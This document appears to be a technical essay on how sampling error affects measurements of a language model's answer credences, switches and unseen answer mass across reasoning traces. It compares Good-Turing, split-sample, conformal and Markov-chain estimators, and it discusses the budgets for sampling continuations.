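Sampling error can also change which answer leads. The study defines the leader as the set of all answers tied for first place, and counts a switch whenever that set changes. If A leads, then ties with B, then leads again, the study counts two switches, although B was never ahead.

With two possible answers and unchanging credences, two samples of 16 have different leaders this often:

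| Credences in A and B | Chance of a false switch |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 64% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 45% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.01% |

False switches, like false movement, are common while the model's probability is spread across several answers and rare once it is concentrated on one. They are especially common when many answers are equally likely. Sixteen samples from 100 equally likely answers are all different 28% of the time, in which case all 16 tie for the lead. If the correct answer is among them, the study counts it as dominant at that checkpoint.

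The study sorts failures by which answer leads at each checkpoint. A wrong answer is "never discovered" if the correct answer never led, an "escape" if the correct answer led at the start but not at the end, and a "failed rescue" if it led only in between. Suppose the correct answer has a credence of 0.40 and one wrong answer has 0.60 at each of the first 15 checkpoints, and the trace then ends on the wrong answer. The right label is "never discovered", but only 0.7% of such traces would get it, because the correct answer leads or ties in 28% of samples and one such sample is enough to change the label. About 71% would count as failed rescues and 28% as escapes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues connect both of these types with overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model away from the right answer, but in this example the wrong answer had the higher credence throughout.

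More frequent checkpoints create more chances for false switches, but they can also detect real changes that wider spacing misses, so counts from studies with different spacing are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues counted traces that had a correct forced answer at some point but ended wrong. Among the same 240 traces, they found five such traces with checkpoints every 1,024 or 512 tokens and seven with checkpoints every 256. They took the most probable token at each position of the forced answer, so these counts contain no sampling error from the forced answers.

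Unseen answers affect commitment less, because the sampled frequency of an answer named in advance is right on average however many other answers are missing. Sampling error still matters near the threshold of 0.8, which requires at least 13 of the 16 samples to agree. If the model's credence in A is 0.85 at ten checkpoints in a row, A meets the threshold at all ten only 9% of the time. In the other 91%, the reported commitment comes too late. With a credence of 0.95, A meets the threshold at all ten checkpoints 93% of the time.

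### Late discovery

An answer with a credence of 0.05 is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time, so its first appearance is a poor guide to when the model first gave it any probability. If an answer's credence is 0.01 from the beginning, it first appears around the seventh checkpoint on average, about 90 tokens into the trace.

A model can therefore seem to keep giving credence to new answers even when its credences don't change. In the running example, the first sample contains about four of the 25 rare answers, and by the sixteenth checkpoint about 23 of them will have appeared at least once.

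An answer that a model can produce may also fail to appear in far more than 16 attempts. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), one test set contained only problems that a model had failed to solve in an initial round of sampling, so its measured success rate on them was 0%. In fresh rounds of 128 attempts per problem, the model solved about 19% of them at least once.

Token limits can also delay an answer. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sampled four continuations from each of various points in the reasoning of two small models, with a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens per continuation. Bulut placed the apparent breakthrough at the first point where at least three of the four continuations were correct, provided the same was true at the next point. On some problems with an apparent breakthrough partway through, the model could succeed from just the first 16 tokens of its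 reasoning when the budget was raised to 4,096. The answer had appeared late because the remaining reasoning did not fit into 1,024 tokens until then.

Small samples made this worse, since a model with an even chance of success succeeds on at least three of four attempts 31% of the time. Bulut also compared each point with starting from scratch on the same total number of tokens. Under this comparison, only one of 178 model-problem pairs counted as a case where the earlier reasoning itself made the solution reachable.

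The 600-token limit in the answer-distribution study could also put unfinished early continuations in the category for unreadable answers. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem. In its first run, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens, 35 outputs from the model's thinking mode committed to no answer, and the limit had cut off 31 of them in the middle of their reasoning. The share of outputs that committed to a wrong answer ranged from 45% to 95% across conditions, which made thinking appear to help. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the range rose to 85% to 100% and the apparent benefit disappeared.

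### One answer per step

Datta and colleagues recorded one forced answer after each sentence. For multiple-choice and numeric questions, they took the most probable option or token, so the recorded answer has no sampling error. They sampled the search queries at a temperature of 0.6, so two queries can differ by chance even if the distribution they were drawn from is unchanged.

The recorded answers often changed for a few sentences and then changed back. On numeric questions, Qwen3-4B's answer changed 7.2 times per trace on average. Datta and colleagues smoothed the trajectories by accepting a new answer only after it had lasted several sentences, which reduced the average to 1.6 changes. Smoothing also moved the last change earlier, so 1,193 tokens of reasoning followed it instead of 847.

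The paper's headline figures, 32% of queries with a changed answer and 760 tokens after the last change, appear to come from the smoothed trajectories. When the four tasks are weighted by number of questions, the answer changed in 37% of queries before smoothing and 31% after. When the tasks are weighted equally, the average number of tokens after the last change is about 550 before smoothing and 756 after.

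Smoothing makes more difference on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. The share of reasoning after the last change was 16% in the original trajectories and 33% in the smoothed ones. Smoothing removes short-lived changes on the assumption that they are noise. But when the researcher records the most probable token, a change means that a different token did become the most probable, even if only by a small margin.

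A single answer also leaves out most of the distribution. "A" could be the recorded answer at two steps even if its credence rises from 0.30 to 0.99 between them. A single answer is no use for estimating the unseen mass either, because one sampled answer is always a singleton, so the Good-Turing estimate is 1 whatever the model's credences are. For numeric questions, the study records only one token and keeps only questions whose correct answer is a single token. If the model splits numbers into digits, the study can miss a change between wrong answers such as 12 and 15.

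The current answer also does not determine what the model would conclude if it continued. Of Zhou and colleagues' 379 points with a correct forced answer, 12 came from traces that had ended in a wrong answer. Only 48% of new continuations from those 12 points kept the correct answer, compared with 98% from the others. A record of one forced answer per step would not distinguish the two groups.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this by checking whether each forced answer is correct when it is given and whether it stays correct at every later checkpoint. The second check requires the finished trace and still concerns forced answers.

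Evidence from probabilities supports the idea that models often settle on an answer early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used the model's scores for possible answers after each reasoning step and found that models typically went from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

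Datta and colleagues also trained a classifier to stop the reasoning once the answer had settled. On numeric questions with Qwen3-4B, saving about 500 tokens lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while saving about 1,050 tokens lowered it by 19 points. Some of those losses may come from the classifier's mistakes, so they don't show that the answers had settled late.

### Which conclusions could change

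The calculations above suggest which published conclusions depend on sample size, but this still needs to be tested. Drawing a second set of continuations at the same checkpoints would show how much of the measured movement is sampling error.

Several results hold despite sampling error. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that entropy does not determine which answers are credible, since credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in two answers have the same entropy as 0.1 and 0.9. Sampling error can't affect that proof or the accuracy of the original traces, and the average credence in the correct answer is unbiased. Instruction tuning probably does narrow the distribution, as reported, because small samples usually understate the spread of broad distributions more than that of narrow ones, which would make the measured difference too small.

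Differences in movement and switching are less reliable. A model with a broader distribution shows more false movement and generally more false switches, so part of the reported effect of instruction tuning and temperature on movement and switching could be due to the difference in breadth.

The high directness of short traces may have a similar cause. If nothing changes along a trace, every pair of samples differs by about the same amount, so directness is roughly one divided by the number of steps. That is about 0.25 for the average short trace, which has four steps between checkpoints, and about 0.07 for a 240-token trace, which has 15.

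Sampling error also contributes to the variation between traces. The study reports that the rate of switching varies more within a model and task than between them, with a standard deviation of 0.27 per step. It describes this variation as meaningful. If every trace had 15 steps and constant credences of 0.60 and 0.40, the measured rate would still have a standard deviation of 0.16. Two such traces would appear to have different leaders at 45% of checkpoints, which would look like different dynamics behind the same entropy.

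Datta and colleagues' finding that many answers never change is fairly robust to sampling error. Random draws create extra changes, so they can make a stable model look unstable but rarely the reverse. The finding concerns only the leading forced answer, so concluding that "the model had decided" also requires the credences.

Comparisons between models in the answer-distribution study may still rank them correctly, because every model had 16 continuations per checkpoint. The ranking is often correct when the distributions have similar shapes. For example, a model with 1,000 equally likely answers has a higher average measured entropy than one with 100, although the measured values are 2.76 and 2.67 nats, while the true values are 6.91 and 4.61.

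The ranking can reverse when the shapes differ:

| Quantity | Model | True value | Average from 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Half its probability on one answer, half spread evenly over 1,000 others | 4.15 | 1.71 |
| Entropy | 30 equally likely answers | 3.40 | 2.46 |
| Movement in one step | Four equally likely answers, unchanged | 0 | 0.24 |
| Movement in one step | Credence in A rises from 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

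In both pairs, the model with the higher true value has the lower measured value. Adding more questions won't fix this, because it reduces the scatter around these averages without changing them. Equal sample sizes are therefore least reassuring when one distribution is broad and the other narrow, as with base and instruction-tuned models.

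## Sampling designs that measure the unseen share along a reasoning trace

If a researcher uses the same 16 continuations to list the answers and to measure the share of answers not on the list, the measured share is always zero. The researcher can avoid this by making the list from one set of continuations and measuring the unlisted share on a fresh set from the same step.

Suppose 16 continuations gave the answers A to F, and 3 of 32 fresh ones give something else. Once the list is fixed, each fresh continuation has the same chance of giving an unlisted answer, and that chance is the unlisted mass. The number of fresh continuations that do so therefore follows a binomial distribution. The estimate is 3/32, or about 9%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 25%. For any distribution of answers, this method gives estimates that are right on average and intervals that are valid.

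The design requires the researcher to choose the number of fresh continuations in advance and sample them from the same text with the same settings. The program that groups answers must match each fresh answer to the fixed list without changing the classes based on the new answers.

If the researcher adds the three new answers to the list after the test, the unlisted mass can only shrink, so 25% remains a valid upper limit, but 2% is no longer a valid lower limit.

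Splitting also helps when no new answers appear. The earlier 17% limit for 16 identical answers did not hold once a sample contained two different answers. If 16 fresh continuations all give answers on a fixed list, the same 17% limit holds at 95% confidence, whether the list has one answer or six.

If each of ten steps has an independent 95% interval, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one interval misses its true value. For a claim about the whole trace, the researcher can use 99.5% intervals instead, which widens the interval above to about 1% to 32%.

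### Splitting compared with Good-Turing

Good-Turing uses every continuation both to build the list and to test it, so it needs no separate set. The table compares the two methods on 32 continuations from the running example, with its three common answers and 25 rare ones:

| | Good-Turing on all 32 | 16 for the list, 16 for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Average share being estimated | 0.18 | 0.23 |
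| Typical error | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Typical error for the worst distribution | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| Correlation with the true share | −0.65 | 0.40 |

Good-Turing is more accurate here, and the unseen probability it estimates is smaller because 32 continuations miss fewer answers than 16 do. Splitting has the smaller worst-case error, but it measures the probability of answers missing from a shorter list.

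A split-sample estimate is positively correlated with the true unseen mass, because the more probability a list of answers misses, the more likely each fresh continuation is to fall outside it. The Good-Turing estimate can move the opposite way. As in the bits problem, catching rare answers lowers the true unseen mass but raises the estimate. *Linear Estimation of the Probability of Discovering a New Species* (Starr, 1979) studied estimates of what a sample missed that are calculated after extending it by a few items. These estimates are right on average but can be strongly negatively correlated with the true value. The best known is due to Robbins, and *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes* (Cohen and Sackrowitz, 1990) describes it as essentially the same as Good's. *On the species and related problems* (Yatracos, 1991) later gave an alternative with a high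 positive correlation.

Intervals are also simpler with a split sample. *Confidence bounds for the probability of unobserved species* (Stock, 1991) compares several bounds based on singletons. The best one-sided 95% bound adds 1.64 × √(0.61/(n + 1)) to the singleton estimate. With 3 singletons among 32 answers, this gives an upper limit of 0.32. If 3 of 32 fresh answers are missing from the list in a split design, the one-sided binomial limit is 0.23, but this design needs additional continuations to build the list. With no singletons, Stock's bound is 0.22, while the binomial limit for 0 of 32 is 0.09.

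A researcher can also test each half against the list from the other and average the two results. Averaging reduces the variance, but the simple binomial interval no longer applies because the same continuations affect both results.

### Pooling continuations from different steps

An answer that is rare at one step may be common at another, so combining the samples from all the steps gives a longer list. It also changes what the Good-Turing estimate means. Suppose a researcher samples 16 continuations at an early step and 16 at a late one:

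| Answer | Early step | Late step | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pool has three singletons among 32 answers, so its Good-Turing estimate is 0.09. This estimates the chance of a new answer if the researcher picks one of the two steps with equal probability and samples one more continuation there. It does not estimate that chance for either step alone.

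The mixture can differ greatly from both of its parts. If the 16 early continuations all give different answers and the 16 late ones all give the same answer, which none of the early ones gave, the pooled estimate is 0.50. Increasing the late sample to 64 lowers the estimate to 0.20, even though the model is unchanged.

*Forking* (2026) faces a similar problem in estimating how often new text follows the contexts in a training set. It notes that the Good-Turing identity holds for a fixed context, but that pooling contexts requires a model of how their counts arise. In a reasoning trace, the researcher chooses how many continuations to sample at each step, so the mixture weights are known. Randomly reordering the samples does not separate the steps either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* averages its curves of distinct answers over 150 random orderings because its samples arrive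 in groups, but the averaged curves still describe the mixture.

The researcher can recover a figure for each step by holding back one of that step's continuations at a time and comparing it with everything else in the pool:

estimate for step k = (answers from step k that occur nowhere else in the pool) / (continuations sampled at step k)

In the example, the early estimate is 2/16, or 0.125, because of E and F, and the late estimate is 1/16, or 0.06, because of G. The pooled estimate is the average of the two estimates, 0.09.

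The derivation is the same as for ordinary Good-Turing. The answer of a held-back continuation from step k is an independent draw from p_k, so the chance that it is new is the probability p_k gives to answers missing from the rest of the pool. The rest of the pool has one fewer continuation from step k than the full pool, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, as Hsu points out for a single sample.

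Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012) apply the same estimator to power-grid security in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*. They draw possible faults from several probability distributions and estimate which is most likely to produce a dangerous fault they haven't seen. Their guarantees assume that no dangerous fault can come from two distributions. Neighbouring reasoning steps usually share most of their answers, so those guarantees don't apply to them. The leave-one-out argument needs only independent draws, so this overlap doesn't affect it.

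The step-specific estimate also differs from Good-Turing applied to one step's sample alone. The early step's sample has three singletons and the late step's has two, which gives separate estimates of 0.19 and 0.125. The pooled estimates are lower because D appears at both steps. They measure the probability outside the combined list of seven answers, while the separate estimates measure the probability outside each step's own list.

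### Scoring one shared list at every step

For forced answers from a model with readable probabilities, the researcher can also score the whole pooled list at every step. The researcher adds up the full probabilities of each answer's known wordings, without dividing by the total, and plots the remaining probability as a separate line.

In the bits problem, a list might contain "20", "19" and two other numbers. With invented credences, the result could look like this:

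| Point in the trace | "20" | "19" | Two other listed answers | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| After the mistaken argument | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| After the conversion | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 |

Every row uses the same list, so a drop in the last column means the model moved probability onto the listed strings, though it may have changed only its wording.

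A high remainder shows where to search for more answers. If a search before any reasoning finds "17" with probability 0.20, adding it lowers the first remainder from 0.45 to 0.25. The researcher then scores "17" at the other points too. The lines for the existing answers don't change.

Even with seven answers and three wordings of each, this takes only about 3,000 short passes for a trace of 144 sentences.

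Subtraction works only if the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. It fails if the researcher keeps only the outputs that are numbers, because the total probability of all numbers is unknown. Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, addresses such problems, where each sampled item's probability is known only up to a common factor. In a simple version, if the sampled numbers have a combined probability of 0.60 and the Good-Turing estimate of their coverage is 0.90, then all numbers together have a probability of about 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. Braams develops estimators that make better use of the known probabilities than counting alone.

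The researcher can count how many fresh continuations at each step fall outside the shared list. A pooled list draws on later steps, so the constant-average check does not apply to it.

### When to stop sampling a step

Sampling the same number of continuations at every step wastes compute where the model is nearly certain. Stopping once the Good-Turing estimate is low can end sampling too early, because the estimate can be misleading in small samples. If A has a credence of 0.80 and 20 other answers share the rest, the first five continuations are all A 33% of the time. The estimate is then zero, although 20% of the probability is unseen. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which is about how often to restart a clustering program, rejects a rule based only on Good-Turing for this reason.

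Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, base their stopping rule on how fast the unseen mass is falling. Their method, CPQ, uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's guesses into a set that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works as follows:

1. Sample answers to a question one at a time and group those with the same meaning.
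2. After t answers, estimate how much one more would reduce the unseen mass, using 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that have occurred twice. Stop when this gain falls below a threshold, which some calibration questions with known answers have set to fit the budget.
3. Give each sampled answer a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and give a catch-all called "everything else" a score of 2 minus the Good-Turing estimate.
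4. Find a cutoff that about 95% of the correct answers meet on further calibration questions. For a new question, the set contains every option that meets this cutoff.

The formula for the gain comes from the average unseen mass, which one more draw reduces by the sum of p² × (1 − p)ᵗ over all answers. The expected number of answers that occur exactly twice in t + 2 draws is that sum times (t + 2)(t + 1)/2. Solving for the sum, and approximating t + 1 and t + 2 by t, gives 2N₂/t².

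Among the running example's 16 continuations, only C occurs exactly twice, so the estimated gain is 2/256, or 0.008. The true average gain is 0.005. The estimate is coarse at this sample size because it is zero whenever no answer occurs exactly twice, which happens in nearly half of all such samples.

The estimated gain is also zero at the first draw, so a working version needs a minimum sample size. The rule in the paper's explanation and theorem is to stop when the gain is small, but the printed algorithm has the inequality reversed, apparently because the change in unseen mass is negative.

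Sixteen different answers also give an estimated gain of zero. This makes sense for saving compute, because with 1,000 equally likely answers one more continuation lowers the unseen mass by only 0.001. But a researcher who uses the rule to track openness would take few samples at the most open steps. It is better to use the rule to decide when to stop collecting the list, and then test the list on a fixed number of fresh continuations. The binomial interval remains valid because the list is fixed before the test begins.

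### What the query method guarantees

If new questions are like the calibration questions, CPQ guarantees that the set contains either the correct answer or "everything else" at least 95% of the time. A set with "everything else" always counts as correct but gives the user little information, so a good method rarely includes it.

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ with Llama-3 8B and Mixtral-8x7B against two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, which they extended with the same catch-all. The table gives the share of sets that included it:

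| Questions and target | CPQ | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K arithmetic, 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Geometric shapes, 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Dates, 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The advantage is smaller at some higher targets. At 90% on geometric shapes, CPQ used the catch-all in 76% of sets and CLM in 77%. On dates, CPQ used it more often than CLM, 72% against 63%, but CLM reached only 84% coverage. Avoiding the catch-all also makes the sets longer. On SimpleQA, a set of questions on which GPT-4o often makes up answers, CPQ used the catch-all in 4% of sets at a 60% target, compared with 16% for a simple baseline, but the average number of listed answers rose from 0.85 to 3.5.

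The guarantee is about correct answers, whereas a credence trajectory is about the model's own distribution. If a model always answers 20 and the truth is 19, its unseen mass is zero even though the correct answer is missing from its samples. CPQ handles such cases through calibration. Sampled answers score at most 1 and the catch-all scores at least 1, so when the correct answer is missing from too many calibration samples, the cutoff rises above 1 and the catch-all is included.

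Meeting the 95% target is not evidence that the estimated unseen mass is accurate, because the guarantee would hold even if the Good-Turing estimates were badly wrong. For example, if a bug halved every estimate, the estimates for the calibration questions would be halved too, so the cutoff would adjust and the sets would still meet the target, though they might become less informative.

The experiments sampled whole answers and did not follow the reasoning step by step. To get the guarantee at a particular step, a researcher would need calibration questions with traces cut at comparable points. Other steps of the same trace cannot replace these questions.

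### Why a trace is not one long sample

A design that uses less compute records one answer after each sentence and treats the whole sequence as a single sample. Statisticians have studied unseen mass in sequences of dependent items, mostly for *Markov chains*, in which the next item depends only on the current one.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why ordinary Good-Turing fails when each answer depends on the previous one. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a model to reconsider its answer within one conversation. Each time, the model repeats its previous answer with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws one of 1,000 equally likely answers. After 160 replies it has given about 17 different answers, so the unseen mass is about 0.98. Most of those answers occur several times in a row, so very few appear only once, and the Good-Turing estimate averages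 about 0.01.

WingIt, the remedy from Pananjady and colleagues, ignores replies within a window of size τ. It counts a reply as new if the same answer does not occur at least τ places away. A window of 1 gives ordinary Good-Turing. The window has to be long enough that the chain's state is nearly independent of its state τ steps earlier. Pananjady and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is then at most a constant times τ/n. In simulations where the chain repeated itself half the time, the error stayed constant as n grew with a window of 4 but shrank with a window of 8.

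They also tried the method on *A Tale of Two Cities*, where the next word depends on much more than the current one. The true unseen mass fell from about 0.45 for 600 words to 0.1 for 19,200, and the estimates were close to it. All the windows they tried gave similar errors. So the method can work on some sequences that are not Markov chains.

A reasoning trace violates a more basic assumption of the theory, that the process is stable and has a fixed long-run distribution. The unseen mass the theory estimates belongs to that distribution, but a trace changes as the model reasons, and then it ends. Suppose the forced answer in the bits problem is 20 after each of the first 60 sentences and 19 after each of the remaining 84, always with probability 1. One sample at any sentence would show the only possible answer there, leaving an unseen probability of 0. WingIt's estimate of the unseen mass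 for this sequence is 0 with a window of 30 but 0.67 with a window of 60.

Pananjady and colleagues choose the window by checking how many items in the last third of a sequence are missing from the first third. This works like a split sample if the process is stable. In the bits trace, every answer in the first third is 20 and every answer in the last third is 19, so the check gives 1, which reflects the change of answer. Estimating the unseen mass at a sentence requires several independent samples from that sentence.

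### Spending 320 continuations

Suppose a researcher can afford 320 continuations for a trace of 144 sentences. Ten evenly spaced steps, including the start and the end, are 16 sentences apart and get 32 continuations each. Five steps are 36 sentences apart and get 64 each. The table assumes that the distribution at a step is the one in the running example:

| Design | Error in A's credence of 0.40 | Unseen or unlisted share | Error in that share |
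|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, Good-Turing on 32 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Five steps, Good-Turing on 64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Ten steps, 16 for the list and 16 for the test | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ten steps, 8 for the list and 24 for the test | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

If the aim is to track one answer named in advance, splitting wastes no continuations, because all 32 at a step count towards that answer's credence. The choice is then between sampling at more steps and estimating the credence at each step more precisely. A change between two neighbouring steps has to be about 0.24 to be distinguishable from sampling error at the 95% level with 32 continuations per step, or about 0.17 with 64.

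Splitting the samples into two rounds may be a better way to locate a sudden change. The researcher samples 32 continuations at each of five steps, finds the two neighbouring steps with the largest difference, and samples the other 160 continuations at five new steps between them, spaced six sentences apart. The second round should also show whether the change was real, since the largest of several estimated differences tends to be an overestimate. This plan can miss a credence that rises and falls again between two of the original steps.

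Tracking how open the question remains requires building the list of answers from the same number of continuations at every step, because a larger sample leaves less unseen even if the model has not changed. This is why the five-step design gives an unseen share of 0.13 and the ten-step design gives 0.18 for the same distribution. A list built from 8 continuations leaves an unseen share of 0.31, more than three times the typical error, while in the other designs the share is a little over twice the error. The shorter list therefore separates an open step from a settled one more clearly, although it is a worse record of what the model might say.

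The shortest possible list contains one continuation, and the unlisted share is then the chance that two continuations disagree. The fraction of all pairs at a step that disagree is an unbiased estimate of this chance. In the running sample of 16, 92 of the 120 pairs disagree, or 0.77, which is also the true value. With 32 continuations, the typical error is only 0.06. But the chance of disagreement depends mainly on the common answers. With four equally likely answers it is 0.75, almost the same as in the running example, yet 16 continuations miss an average of only 0.01 of the probability, compared with 0.23 in the running example.

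A pooled list of answers works well for finding steps where the model gives answers that the list lacks. The researcher can build the list from 8 continuations at each of the ten steps, 80 in total, and test it on the other 24 at each step. If every step had the running example's distribution, the list would miss about 0.11 of the probability at each step, and the estimate from 24 continuations would typically be off by about 0.06. A low estimate doesn't mean that the model has settled on an answer at that step, because it may still be spreading its probability over dozens of listed answers.

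Bubeck and colleagues show that sampling all sources equally can be a very inefficient way to build the list when a few sources hold most of the undiscovered items. Suppose the goal is to bring every source's unseen share down to 0.05, and one of ten sources starts at 0.50 while the others are already at 0.05. In their idealised large-scale model, uniform sampling then takes ten times as many draws as the best strategy. Their algorithm samples whichever source has the highest estimated unseen share plus an allowance for uncertainty. With only eight continuations per step, that allowance is larger than any possible difference between the estimates, so the algorithm would start by sampling the steps about equally.
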